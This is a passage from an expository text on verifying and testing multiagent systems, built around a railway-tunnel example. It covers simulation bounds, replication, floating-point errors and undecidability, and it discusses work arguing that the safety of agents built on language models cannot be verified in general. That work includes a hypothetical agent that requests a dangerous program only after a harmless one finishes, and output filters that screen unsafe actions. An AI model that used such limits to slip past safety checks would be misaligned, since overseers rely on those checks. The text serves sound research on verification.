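An error of 0.01 is far too large for a designer who wants to know whether trains collide once in a thousand days or once in a million. The designer can instead calculate how likely it is that no run fails. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This is below 5 per cent when pn is greater than ln 20, or about 3. So if n runs produce no failure, the designer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

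After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. For the robot swarm, 100 successful runs give a bound of roughly 3 per cent. Herd and colleagues needed about two minutes on an office computer to check a property on 100 runs. At that speed, 18,445 runs would take about six hours and 3 million about six weeks.

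The confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, 3,000 successful runs in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. A designer who finds a collision and repairs the rule must start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different design.

All these figures apply only to the population and environment in the model. Suppose the simulated trains arrive independently and never collide in 3 million simulated days. In reality, a snowstorm may stop both trains until the line reopens for both at once, making simultaneous arrivals much more common than in the model. More runs would only tighten the bound for trains that arrive independently. They also wouldn't account for another company's trains that start using the tunnel and react differently to the lights. David, Sichman and Coelho (2005), in *The Logic of the Method of Agent-Based Simulation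 in the Social Sciences*, make the general point that researchers execute and test the program, not the social phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

### A rule for ties

The program may also differ from the model its authors describe. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) tried to reproduce a well-known simulation of cooperation that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod published in 2001. Each of its 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. In each generation, an agent meets a few others at random and gives to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. A gift lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the receiver's by 1. Agents with higher scores tend to have more offspring, which inherit their tag and tolerance apart from occasional mutations.

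With three meetings per generation, the published model had agents giving in 73.6 per cent of meetings, and the new program gave 73.7. With two meetings, the published figure was 4.3 per cent and the new one 42.6. A second re-implementation also produced 42.6, so a simple programming mistake was unlikely. The cause turned out to be a gap in the published description, according to which the program compares each agent with a randomly chosen other and gives an offspring to the one with the higher score. It does not cover ties. Edmonds and Hales tried three ways of settling them:

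| If the scores are equal | Giving rate, two meetings | Giving rate, three meetings |
|---|---|---|
| choose one of the two at random | 42.6% | 73.7% |
| keep the first agent | 4.4% | 73.7% |
| take the randomly chosen other | 49.6% | 73.7% |

The second rule matches the published results. Anyone who had compared the programs only at three meetings would have noticed nothing.

The search also raised doubts about what the model had shown. Agents give if the difference between the tags is less than or equal to their tolerance, so even an agent with zero tolerance has to give to exact copies of itself. When Edmonds and Hales changed "less than or equal to" to "less than", giving stopped completely. When they kept the original comparison but made the copying of tags slightly inexact, the rate of giving at three meetings fell from 73.7 to 4 per cent with random tie-breaking, and to 1.5 per cent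 with the rule that matches the original. The original authors had concluded that giving to others with sufficiently similar tags can establish cooperation. Edmonds and Hales narrow this claim to compulsory giving among identical agents that can copy themselves exactly. File-sharing programs designed on the broader claim might not have cooperated.

Edmonds and Hales conclude that nobody should trust a simulation until others have replicated it independently. *Appearances can be deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) also supports this conclusion. It re-implements Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how social norms evolve and shows that running it for longer, changing some parameters slightly or replacing arbitrary assumptions could produce the opposite results. Axelrod, who contributed to both models, advocated replication himself and especially emphasized it in *Advancing the Art of Simulation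 in the Social Sciences* (2003).

Replication tests whether a second program gives the same result. Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, proposes going further and trying to break a model's conclusion by changing the order in which agents act, the network that connects them, or their behaviour. In Istrate's simplest example, every agent prefers state A to state B and switches to A when its turn comes. The conclusion "eventually all agents are in A" is true if the program picks agents at random, but false if the program can pass over one agent forever. It also fails if agents have any chance, however small, of choosing B by mistake. Random picking still supports the weaker conclusion that each agent will, in the long run, be in A with a probability of one minus the chance of a mistake. To find a rare collision at the tunnel, a designer would do better to look for the worst order of arrivals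 than to sample typical ones.

### Ghosts in the arithmetic

Computers usually store fractions in binary floating point with a fixed number of digits, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly. Adding 0.1 ten times in double precision gives 0.9999999999999999. If a simulated controller adds up time in tenths of a second and is supposed to change a light when the total equals 1, the light never changes.

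Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts (2003), in *The Ghost in the Model (and other effects of floating point arithmetic)*, found a floating-point error in their own model of land use. Each year, managers choose a use for each parcel of land and either gain 0.4 units of wealth or lose 0.6. Anyone whose wealth falls below zero must sell land at 10,000 units a parcel, a price meant to prevent anyone from buying more. One manager had 15 good years and 10 bad ones, which should have left it with exactly zero, but the computer calculated about −0.0000000000000002.

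The program therefore sold the manager's only parcel and credited the manager with 10,000. The debt was too small to affect this sum, so the manager had exactly 10,000, enough to buy a neighbour's parcel. The programmer had assumed that a manager who had just sold land could never afford any. But the program had also removed the manager from the list of decision-makers, so once it bought the parcel, the manager owned land but never chose a use for it and could never go bankrupt.

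Such ghosts are common enough to distort the results. In a version where all managers chose at random between the two uses, each use should have covered about half the land, but the profitable use gradually declined because ghosts kept more and more parcels in the loss-making one. Polhill and colleagues counted 112,227 possible 25-year sequences that should end at exactly zero for the first time. On a Sun workstation, 97,536 of them ended slightly below zero and could produce a ghost. The 2005 version of their paper reports only 27,144 on one Intel PC, so the same program's error rate can vary by machine. None of their published findings about land use had relied on the affected settings.

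They also rewrote one formula in a well-known artificial stock market, replacing (A − C)/B with A/B − C/B, which is mathematically the same. The recorded output differed from the original starting at step 1,926. Adding up the traders' demands in reverse order also changed the output, starting at step 2,007. Judged by eye, the statistical properties that mattered to the market's creators seemed to stay the same. It is therefore safer to compare two programs by their statistics over many runs than to expect identical runs.

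*CharityWorld-JASSS*, a small demonstration model, illustrates two remedies. The program can treat numbers as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance, or it can round results to a fixed number of significant digits. Polhill and colleagues warn that tolerances do not make every model safe. They also tried interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each number so the program can detect when rounding might change the outcome of a comparison. The land model can avoid rounding more simply by counting wealth in whole tenths, so that a good year adds 4 and a bad year subtracts 6.

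### Rules that fit one set of records

Tuning can mislead even when the program is correct. Suppose the designer has one month of arrival records and adjusts the controller to minimize waits in that month. The eastbound freight train usually came just after the hour that month, so the best rule keeps the tunnel free for it then. The next month the timetable changes, and westbound trains wait while the tunnel is empty. The more details of the rule the designer can adjust, the more closely the rule can fit patterns that occurred only by chance in that month.

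To avoid this, the designer should tune the system on some records and test it on others. The test records should also cover different conditions. If both sets come from the same quiet summer, a good result is weak evidence that the system will work in winter. Simulated data do not solve this problem, because a generator built from one month of records will reproduce that month's peculiarities however many seeds the designer uses.

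The same caution applies to models of people, because rules that reproduce the same recorded pattern may predict different outcomes under a new policy. Agent-based modelers also have no accepted standard for checking their models. According to Istrate, they have not even agreed on what verification and validation mean.

### Simulated people who run on language models

A modeller can also have a language model play the agents. The modeller describes a driver and the situation in words and asks the model what the driver does, instead of writing a rule for when the driver loses patience. This can make the agents much more varied and lifelike, but lifelike answers do not prove that the agents behave like the people they represent.

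The modeller can test the simulated choices by comparing them with recorded human ones. If the records come from a famous experiment, however, the results may have been in the language model's training text, and a good match may mostly reflect memorization. Unpublished results, or results collected after the model's training, make a better test. The modeller can also vary the wording of the descriptions and the choice of language model as parameters, because a result that depends on whether the prompt says "driver" or "motorist" is not a finding about traffic.

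Besides the average choice, the comparison has to include how choices vary between people and how they are correlated, since emergent behaviour depends on both. The two drivers at the junction who each go with probability 0.3 collide in 9 per cent of encounters because they choose independently. If one language model plays both drivers and tends to react to the same description in the same way, they may collide in up to 30 per cent of encounters, even though each driver matches the human average.

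To replicate a simulation whose agents use a language model, other researchers need the prompts, the settings and the exact model version as well as the seed. A company may withdraw that version, but using a model with public weights avoids this problem. The number of runs can also be an obstacle. If 100 agents each make one decision at each of 1,000 steps, 18,445 runs require more than 1.8 billion answers from the model.

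Gardelli and colleagues argue that a model of outside agents needs to capture only how they perceive and change their surroundings, and can leave out their reasoning. A modeller could therefore run the language model less often by recording a few thousand of its decisions, fitting simple probabilities to them, and using those for the long series of runs. The modeller would then have to check the simple agents against the language model, and the language model against people.

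## Is there a general method for proving or testing any multiagent system?

Every proof and simulation of the tunnel so far has required ingenuity from a person or an AI system, either to find a statement that stays true at every step or to choose which arrival times to simulate. A general procedure would be far more convenient, but Edmonds and Bryson argued in 2004 that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every multiagent system and every specification, whether the system meets the specification. They concluded that designers should work more like experimental scientists.

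### The programming problem and the checking problem

Edmonds and Bryson pose two problems. The programming problem is to find a method that turns any formal specification into a program that meets it, if such a program exists. The checking problem is to find a method that determines whether any given program meets any given specification. Checking looks easier because the program already exists. They consider single programs because a method that fails for those will also fail for systems made of them.

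A method here means a procedure that a computer could carry out, and they prove that neither problem has one. The proofs rest on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish if it starts with a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. For any proposed program, one can write another that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction was that it would finish.

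The question becomes answerable if we limit it to finitely many programs and inputs. Suppose we number all possible programs and consider only programs 1 and 2 with inputs 1 and 2. Asking whether each program finishes on each input gives four yes-or-no questions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables of answers, exactly one of which is right. A program that stores the right table and looks up the answers therefore exists, even if nobody knows which table is right. The same holds for the first n programs and inputs, for any n. Let Hₙ be the specification "answer correctly, for every program and input up to n, whether the program finishes". Any specification language that can express basic arithmetic can express Hₙ, using a technique the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

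Now suppose a method solved the programming problem. To find out whether program 70 finishes on input 12, we would take the larger number, 70, give H₇₀ to the method, and look up the answer in the table of the program it returned. This would work for every program and input, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A solution to the checking problem would lead to the same contradiction. We would generate every possible table for 70 programs and 70 inputs and give them to the checker one at a time until it confirmed that one met H₇₀. There are 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ such tables, but the proof only requires that the search end eventually, and it would.

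The programs in this second proof only look up entries in a table, so all the difficulty comes from the specification. A designer could try to avoid this difficulty by choosing a specification language without arithmetic, the choice that Edmonds criticises in *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful*. Such a language can express the rule that two trains must never meet. For rules like this, any difficulty would have to come from the agents.

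### Agents that only pass tokens

Edmonds and Bryson describe agents that look harmless and are nevertheless difficult enough. In a GASP system (short for "Giving Agent System with Plans"), each agent has a store of tokens and a fixed set of plans. At every tick of a shared clock, three things happen:

1. Every agent's store grows by one token.
2. Each agent follows the "give" instructions in its current plan. Each instruction passes one token to a named agent, if the giver has any left.
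3. Each agent tests whether a named agent's store is empty. The result determines its plan for the next tick.

These agents can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. The proof starts from a simple programming language known to be just as powerful. Its programs have only two kinds of instruction. One adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is already at zero, then jumps to another instruction if the counter is at zero.

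To add 3 and 2, set counter 1 to 3, counter 2 to 2 and counter 3 to 0, and run this program:

1. Add 1 to counter 1.
2. Subtract 1 from counter 2, and stop if it is then at zero.
3. Subtract 1 from counter 3, and go to instruction 1 if it is then at zero.

Counter 3 is always at zero, so instruction 3 simply sends the program back to the start.

In the GASP version, each counter becomes an agent, and each instruction becomes a plan that all the agents follow at the same tick. Another agent serves as a dump for unwanted tokens. Because every store grows by one token on its own, an agent gives the dump one token to stay level, none to gain a token, and two to lose one.

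| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 gives | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 gives | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Next plan | 2 | stop if agent 2 is empty, otherwise 3 | 1, because agent 3 is empty |

In plan 3, agent 3 has only the token it has just received, so its second gift fails and its store stays at zero. The sum takes five ticks:

| Tick | Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
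|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents have to test the same store in plan 2, or they would get out of sync. Edmonds and Bryson's appendix has each agent test its own store here, which must be a misprint. The program also has a bug when agent 2 starts with no tokens. Agent 1 gains a token before any agent tests a store, so 3 plus 0 comes out as 4.

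Since a store can hold any number of tokens, larger GASP systems can run any program. Suppose a tunnel controller contains a GASP system and turns both lights green if that system ever stops. The formula for the tunnel rule is as short as before, but no method can determine for every such controller whether both lights will ever be green, because this is the halting problem again.

Edmonds and Bryson also cite Rice's theorem, which is about what a program computes, for instance whether it adds any two numbers correctly. They claim too much when they write that no method can decide whether a GASP system belongs to any given set that contains some but not all of these systems. For example, anyone can decide whether a system has exactly three agents by counting them.

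Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the same reasoning to agents that consist of a language model and a computer it can run programs on. Their example is an agent that requests a harmless program first and a dangerous one only after the harmless one finishes. A method that could always predict whether such an agent will do something dangerous would solve the halting problem.

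### Which proofs remain possible

No general method exists for the class of systems that includes the adding program, but a short proof shows that this program works. Let agent 1 start with a tokens and agent 2 with b, where b is at least 1. Whenever plan 1 begins, the two stores together hold a + b tokens. Plan 1 adds a token to agent 1 and plan 2 removes one from agent 2, so after plan 2 the total is a + b again. If agent 2 is now empty, the system stops and agent 1 holds the whole sum. If not, plan 3 leads back to plan 1 without changing either store. Agent 2 loses one token in each round, so the system stops after b rounds. The proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, and writing it exposes the bug, because the argument fails for b = 0.

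Franco and Gershenson show that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent must fail to certify some safe agent. It doesn't follow that some safe agent is missed by every method. The agent they construct for the proof only ever requests the same harmless program. Their own proof establishes that this agent is safe, and a different method could certify it.

The argument also does not apply to systems with finitely many states. Such a system must eventually repeat a state, so a search like AJPF's will end. If nobody could hold more than a million tokens, a computer could in principle determine whether a GASP system ever stops. Franco and Gershenson find that their question also becomes decidable with limits on how much the agent can refer back to, the size of each value, and the running time of each program it requests, provided there is also a way to recognise a dangerous program. Removing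 any one of the three limits makes the question undecidable again.

Designers can also write programs with the proof in mind. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that one can build infinitely many systems with a proven property by starting with a few components that provably have it and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. They also suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe one. At the tunnel, an arbitrarily complicated scheduling program could propose the colours of the lights, and a filter of a few lines of code could change "both green" to "both red". The designer would only have to prove that the filter works and that nothing can bypass it. Since the scheduler might never produce an output, the lights also need a time limit and a default colour.

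Edmonds and Bryson's theorems establish that every method fails for some specifications, which may or may not be ones that anybody needs. The theorems don't support their conclusion that attempts to mechanise programming formally are bound to fail except in the simplest cases. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave formal specifications to ordinary language models, which had to produce programs together with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. No model will succeed with every specification, but a failure usually does little harm, because the designer can see that the proof is missing.

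### Small environments with long memories

A problem that a computer can solve in principle may still take too long in practice. Checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time if the model lists every state, but designers usually describe a multiagent system as a set of programs that run side by side. Checking the formula is then PSPACE-complete, according to *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs*.

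Wooldridge, partly with Paul Dunne, studied the finite counterpart of the programming problem. The designer has a description of an environment and wants to know whether any agent could do a certain job in it. The job may be to reach one of several goal states, such as the far side of the tunnel, or to stay out of certain bad states. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Several new states may be possible, and the agent must succeed whichever occurs. The question is undecidable if there is no limit on the number of actions, and PSPACE-complete if there is one.

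Stewart proves in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* that the question about goal states remains PSPACE-complete even if the environment has only three states and the agent only two actions. The difficulty comes from the environment's memory. For example, a controller might let a train through only if the train's entire record of waiting and approaching passes some complicated test. If the train has two possible actions at each step and the controller two possible responses, there are 4²⁰ different records after 20 steps, or about 1.1 trillion, and the right next action may be different for each. When the response depends only on the current state, the designer can work backwards from the goal in time polynomial in the number of states, as in the calculation of what the eastbound train can force. This is a reason to give a platform rules that depend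 on the present situation and not on long records.

Checking LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete, but Spin verified one for the rubbish-collecting robots in only 65 seconds. Stewart therefore seems too pessimistic in considering PSPACE-complete problems beyond the heuristic methods that often work for NP-complete ones. These classifications describe the worst cases, and a designer has to try verifying a particular system to find out whether it is one of them.

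### Goals, specifications and people who adapt

Edmonds and Bryson's second argument would hold even if a computer could check every program instantly. Designers often know only part of the setting in which a system will operate. They can write down precise goals, which may be wrong, or vague ones, such as responding to users' changing demands. If the goal is vague, Edmonds and Bryson argue, a specification close to it will be too abstract for anyone to guarantee that the code meets it, and nobody can be sure that a specification detailed enough to compare with the code serves the goal. They add that intermediate specifications only introduce more uncertainty.

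The last step of this argument is doubtful, because a refinement proof establishes that the detailed specification meets the abstract one. But no proof can establish that the first formal specification matches what people want.

That gap can also widen once the system is in use, because people adapt to it. Edmonds and Bryson give the example of fraud detection software, which almost inevitably changes the kinds of fraud people attempt. Something similar could happen at the tunnel without any bad intent. Suppose a new controller cuts the waits, so planners remove the spare minutes from the timetable and run more trains. The controller still meets its specification, but passengers wait as long as before and one late train now delays all the others. An analysis of the old timetable could not have revealed this, because the controller's success caused the change.

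In 1998, Wooldridge and Jennings advised designers to use no more than about ten agents and to avoid making them too complex or letting them communicate too much. Edmonds and Bryson object that this excludes the messy settings where people most need multiagent systems. The advice is reasonable for a tunnel, but the designer of an online market can't follow it because they can't limit the market to ten traders.

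### Three kinds of complexity

To explain why design alone is not enough, Edmonds and Bryson distinguish three ways a system can be complex. A system is syntactically complex if running it is the only way to find out how it will behave from its initial set-up. They mention pseudo-random number generators and cellular automata as examples, and many GASP systems would also qualify.

A system is semantically complex if every formal description of it is incomplete. Software can be semantically complex in practice, even though its full code is a complete description. If different companies wrote the agents, nobody may have all the code. Even complete code is of little use for controlling a system if nobody can predict from it what the system will do. Designers then have to use several models, each valid in its own context. A railway might have one model for normal traffic and another for snow.

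Analytic complexity means that one cannot divide the system into independent parts without losing some of its behaviour. Suppose one program controls only the eastbound light, another controls only the westbound light, and each turns its light green when a train arrives. Together they can turn both lights green, which neither can do alone. Franco and Gershenson likewise conclude that agents provably safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that use language models, found no general framework for deriving the safety of an arbitrary multiagent system from the properties of its agents.

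Edmonds and Bryson infer that a science of multiagent systems may resemble zoology, with many kinds of agents and teams and no theory that covers them all. That may well be true, but particular kinds could still have good theories. Self-organising systems such as robot swarms, for instance, had usually been designed by trial and error. Li and Smith developed a systematic way to design them by refinement, with a proof that the designer can build up in three steps.

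### Publishing claims that others can test

Designers who cannot derive a system's behaviour can still collect evidence about it. Edmonds and Bryson propose that anyone who publishes code for reuse should attach hypotheses about what it does. Other people must be able to test each hypothesis by running the code, and the predicted result should be unlikely to occur by chance. The code's authors and later users then record their test results, including the range of settings, the number of runs and the statistical significance.

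An entry for the tunnel might read: "With four-minute crossings and independent arrivals of six to twelve trains an hour, the average wait is below nine minutes." A railway with ten trains an hour could rely on this. A railway with 14 would see that it was outside the tested range. That warning would be valuable because the queueing formula gives an average wait of 28 minutes at that rate. The railway could then run its own tests and add them to the record.

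Edmonds and Bryson use the example of the genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution. Its behaviour depends on chance, so they think proofs about it are unlikely except in artificially simple cases. Mathematicians have also proved that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A claim about such a method is therefore useful only if it specifies the kind of problem, and perhaps how the chance of success depends on the size of the problem and the number of generations. Researchers could try to refute these claims or formulate broader ones about whole classes of problems. Edmonds and Bryson hope that trust in code would then grow as trust in hypotheses does in the natural sciences, through repeated failures to prove them wrong.

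In a follow-up, *Using the Experimental Method to Produce Reliable Self-Organised Systems*, Edmonds (2004) used artificial evolution to produce agent systems of the same simple but powerful kind, some of which could perform simple tasks. Nobody had wholly designed these systems, so Edmonds argues that people have to study them as scientists study nature.

Fromm agrees with the experimental method but thinks it isn't enough by itself. The number of possible systems grows exponentially with the number of their elements and states, so a designer who only experiments could search forever. Fromm therefore wants to add a formal element to keep the search directed at the system's overall objectives.

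### Why tests cannot cover every condition

The number of possible conditions also grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe each one, which limits what anyone can learn by testing a single system. Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, considers an observer who records how a system responds under different conditions but doesn't look inside it. If a condition takes c bits to describe and a response takes r bits, a complete record takes r × 2ᶜ bits, because it needs one entry for each of the 2ᶜ conditions.

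Suppose a tunnel controller reads 40 sensors, each either on or off. The sensors have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 13 days. With 60 sensors, it would take more than 36,000 years. These figures assume that the controller responds only to the current readings. If it also responds to the previous readings, 40 sensors produce 2⁸⁰ cases.

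Agents that read messages are far harder to test exhaustively. Bar-Yam estimates that a sentence of nearly 200 letters contains about 200 bits of information, so there are roughly 10⁶⁰ possible sentences. Computer chips reached a similar number of possible inputs in the 1990s, when Intel sold processors that turned out to have errors despite extensive testing. The socket for its Pentium chips had 273 pins, though not all of them were inputs. Manufacturers responded by dividing chips into modules that they could test separately. Two modules with 20 inputs each need about 2.1 million tests, plus some tests of the connection between them, instead of the 1.1 trillion needed to test them together. Bar-Yam notes that analytically complex systems don't divide so neatly.

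Random tests are unlikely to find a single rare fault. If one of the 2⁴⁰ sensor combinations makes the controller turn both lights green, 3 million random tests have about 1 chance in 370,000 of including it. Random testing may be good enough if the combination is equally rare in practice, but not if a saboteur can look for it.

Franco and Gershenson prove a related limit for testers who can only run an agent and observe its responses. Suppose the agent responds to the last ten entries in its record, and each entry is a digit. In the worst case, the tester has to observe the agent in more than 10 billion situations before declaring it safe. The tester can't skip any situation the agent can reach, because another agent could behave identically in all the others and do something dangerous in that one.

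Bar-Yam argues that complex systems need theory more than simple ones do. People often assume the reverse, that theory suits simple systems, such as those in physics, and that complex ones require observation. But the more conditions can affect a system, the smaller the share that anyone can observe, and the more an observer needs a model to predict the rest. Even studies presented as free of theory rely on theoretical assumptions. Researchers who ignore patients' other medicines in a drug trial assume that these make no difference, and an engineer who tests a machine at 10 and 20 degrees usually assumes that it will behave similarly at 15.

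The adding program shows how theory can make testing more effective. If each of the two numbers can be anything from 0 to 1,048,575, there are again 2⁴⁰ cases. The program fails only if the second number is zero, so 10,000 random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the bug. A tester who knows that the agents add a token before they check anything would first try zero as the second number.

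Bar-Yam believes that theory does not bring certainty either, because nobody can check a model's predictions in more than a few of the possible cases. This is true of snowstorms and of other companies' trains. It is less true of a short program whose code the designer has. The proof about the two token stores, for example, covers every case except zero without any testing, though it still assumes that the computer carries out the plans as written.

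Edmonds and Bryson trust experiments far more than theory, but their published hypotheses are models in Bar-Yam's sense. Nobody can test every arrival rate between six and twelve trains an hour, so a claim about the whole range assumes that the wait changes smoothly between the tested rates. Queueing theory supports that assumption. It also shows why the claim does not extend to 15 trains an hour, where the tunnel would have to be in use every minute and the queue would grow without limit.

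## What happens to the guarantees when agents can join and leave?

The tested claim about waits at the tunnel holds only for a certain range of traffic, and the proof that trains never meet only for a certain set of trains. In an open system, trains that the designer did not plan for may join later. Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in the magazine *BYTE* in 1985, and again in *Open Information Systems Semantics for Distributed Artificial Intelligence* (1991), that open systems contain conflicting information and so cannot be based on a single consistent theory.

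### Two theories of one power station

Different people build the parts of an open system separately, for their own purposes, and keep changing them. Hewitt and de Jong held in *Open Systems* that these parts share only the ability to communicate. Information in the system comes from many sources at different times, and Hewitt thought it was bound to contain contradictions.

*Organizational Semantics* (Hewitt, 1987) uses the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California as an example. An engineer can use a small theory about the emergency shutdown system to prove that the plant is safe on 1 July 1987, and another about earthquakes and meltdowns to prove that it is not. Hewitt calls such small, internally consistent models microtheories. Anyone who merges these two contradictory microtheories into one database can prove anything, which is the same problem Dignum had with the overdrawn account.

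The same problem could arise in the tunnel if one company's trains report leaving when the locomotive comes out and another's report it when the last wagon does. A controller that treats both reports alike will eventually record the tunnel as clear while a track sensor records it as occupied.

Hewitt also argued that deduction cannot determine an outcome that depends on which message arrives first. For example, two people share an account that contains $100, and at the same moment one asks to withdraw $70 and the other $80. The bank pays whoever's request arrives first, and nobody can deduce the order of arrival from the program and the two requests. His remedy was for the parts of a system to negotiate by comparing the assumptions behind their conflicting conclusions. In *Offices are Open Systems* (1987), he proposed due process as a central activity of organisations that handle information.

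The bank example proves less than Hewitt wanted. The argument works for either order, so anyone can deduce that exactly one of the two gets the money, though not which one. The proofs about trains that arrive together work the same way. In the Diablo Canyon case, if two proofs contradict each other, at least one has a false premise, and someone can look for it. Hewitt valued deduction within a microtheory, partly because other people can check a proof without knowing when or where its author wrote it. His argument counts against a single theory of everything the participants believe, but a designer may not need one. It can be enough to prove a property of a small model and state what the model assumes about newcomers.

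### Counting the changes a newcomer requires

Adding an agent may force the designer to change existing ones. Jamroga and colleagues measure a model's openness by how much change is needed. They insert the new agent into the model and count the fewest elementary changes that turn the result into a proper model of the same kind with one more agent than before. Without the condition on the number of agents, deleting the new agent would always count as a repair.

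They apply the measure to a puzzle by the cryptographer David Chaum. Several cryptographers are having dinner and want to find out whether one of them or their employer is paying, without exposing a colleague who pays. Each pair of neighbours at the round table tosses a coin that only those two can see. Everyone then announces whether the two coins they see are the same or different, except that a payer says the opposite. Since two people see each coin, the number who announce "different" is even if the employer is paying and odd if a cryptographer is.

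Jamroga and colleagues model three versions of this dinner, which differ greatly in openness:

| How the cryptographers communicate | Changes to add one to a table of n | Changes to go from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a private channel for each pair | 10n + 54 | 1,990 |
| announcements to the whole table | 54 | 540 |
| announcements, with neighbours found during the dinner | 0 | 0 |

In the last version, the cryptographers pair up over several rounds of announcing and listening, so the agents do the work that the designer would otherwise do by hand. Jamroga and colleagues consider the difference between 54 and 0 more important than it looks, because with any number above zero, somebody has to work out the correct changes.

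They also model the tunnel but do not calculate its openness. Their controller has a separate state and separate messages for each train, so the designer has to extend it for every new train but can leave the other trains unchanged. The controller in Kouvaros and colleagues' tunnel only distinguishes red from green and needs no changes, but the designer still has to know that the trains remain safe when more are added.

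### Proving a property for every number of agents

Parameterised verification means proving a property for systems of every fixed size at once. The usual approach is to find a cutoff, a number of agents such that a formula is true with that many agents if and only if it is true with every larger number. The designer then only has to check sizes up to the cutoff. For the tunnel worked out by hand, the cutoff cannot be 1, because the formula "no train is ever in the tunnel" is true for one train, which can never enter alone, but false for two.

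*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes a class of systems in which the cutoff is the number of agents that appear in the formula. In these systems, all agents run the same program, and every action involves either one agent or all of them.

Suppose the formula mentions two agents. If we take any run with 30 agents and delete the other 28, what remains is a possible run of two agents, because neither of them ever needed a particular one of the others. We can also add 28 agents to any run of two by letting each newcomer copy the first agent's moves immediately after it makes them. The copies are then ready for every joint action, so they never block one. The formula therefore holds for 30 agents exactly when it holds for two. Copying takes extra steps, which is one reason the formula must not contain the operator X ("next").

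Kouvaros and Lomuscio test this on robots that move in step, each along its own track. A robot's sensor may be wrong by one position, and the robot halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. They wanted to prove that a halted robot knows that all the others are in the goal region, positions 2 to 4. Ordinary model checking took 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868 seconds for 60, whose model has about 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ states. For 90 robots, the tool had not finished building the model after an hour. With the cutoff, it only had to check a model of two robots, which has 201 states. This took less than a tenth of a second and proved the property for any number of robots.

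The tunnel does not belong to this class. Trains compete for one signal, so deleting a train from a run can change what the others can do. Some systems have no cutoff. These proofs also apply only when the number of agents stays constant within each run. They cover a railway with five trains or one with six, but not one that starts with five and receives a sixth during the run.

### Letting agents come and go

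Kouvaros and colleagues removed this last restriction in 2019. A run of their open railway begins with a green signal and no trains. At each step, one of three things happens:

- The trains present and the controller all act together, as in the closed tunnel.
- A new train joins. It starts outside the tunnel and receives a number that no train has had before.
- A train leaves the system, whatever it is doing at the time.

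When a train joins or leaves the system, nothing else changes. Formulas can refer to all agents, as in "no two trains are ever in the tunnel at the same time". They can also refer to whether an agent is present. A train that has left the system does not count as being in the tunnel or anywhere else.

This convention affects guarantees about individual agents. Kouvaros and colleagues give an example specification that requires every drone in a swarm to know that it will eventually reach its position. In their open model, a drone that is still on its way cannot know this, because it may leave first. The designer has to require something weaker, for instance that each drone eventually reaches its position or leaves.

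Trains still never meet when they can join and leave the system. The proof for a fixed number of trains used the invariant that exactly one train is in the tunnel whenever the signal is red. With joining and leaving, "exactly one" only needs to become "at most one", since the train in the tunnel may leave the system. New trains start outside the tunnel and departures only remove trains, so neither can violate the new invariant.

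### Counting with trains

This proof applies to one particular railway. No method can verify every open system, which Kouvaros and colleagues prove by using agents to build a lossy counter machine. Such a machine adds and subtracts like the counter machines behind the token-passing agents, but any of its counters may also drop spontaneously at any moment.

To build a lossy counter machine from a railway, we give each counter its own siding, and the number of trains in the siding is the counter's value. The controller's state records which instruction comes next. To add 1 to a counter, the controller sends a free train to its siding, or waits for a new train to join if none is free. The counters have no upper limit because any number of trains can join. The losses occur when a train in a siding leaves the system, which lowers that counter by 1.

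Before the program starts, the controller puts arbitrary numbers of trains into the sidings and jumps to an arbitrary instruction, so the formula "the machine eventually stops" covers every starting point. Mayr had already proved that no algorithm can decide for every lossy counter machine whether it always stops, wherever it starts. An algorithm that could check every formula on every open system could also decide this, so no such algorithm exists.

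### A decidable class and a partial procedure

The proof does not rule out classes of open systems that a computer can check. In what Kouvaros and colleagues call a collective system, an agent's next state may depend on which actions the others perform, but not on who performs them or how many do. An agent also cannot detect whether any other agent has performed the same action as it has. Some robot swarms are collective systems, but the tunnel is not, because an approaching train can proceed only if no other train is approaching.

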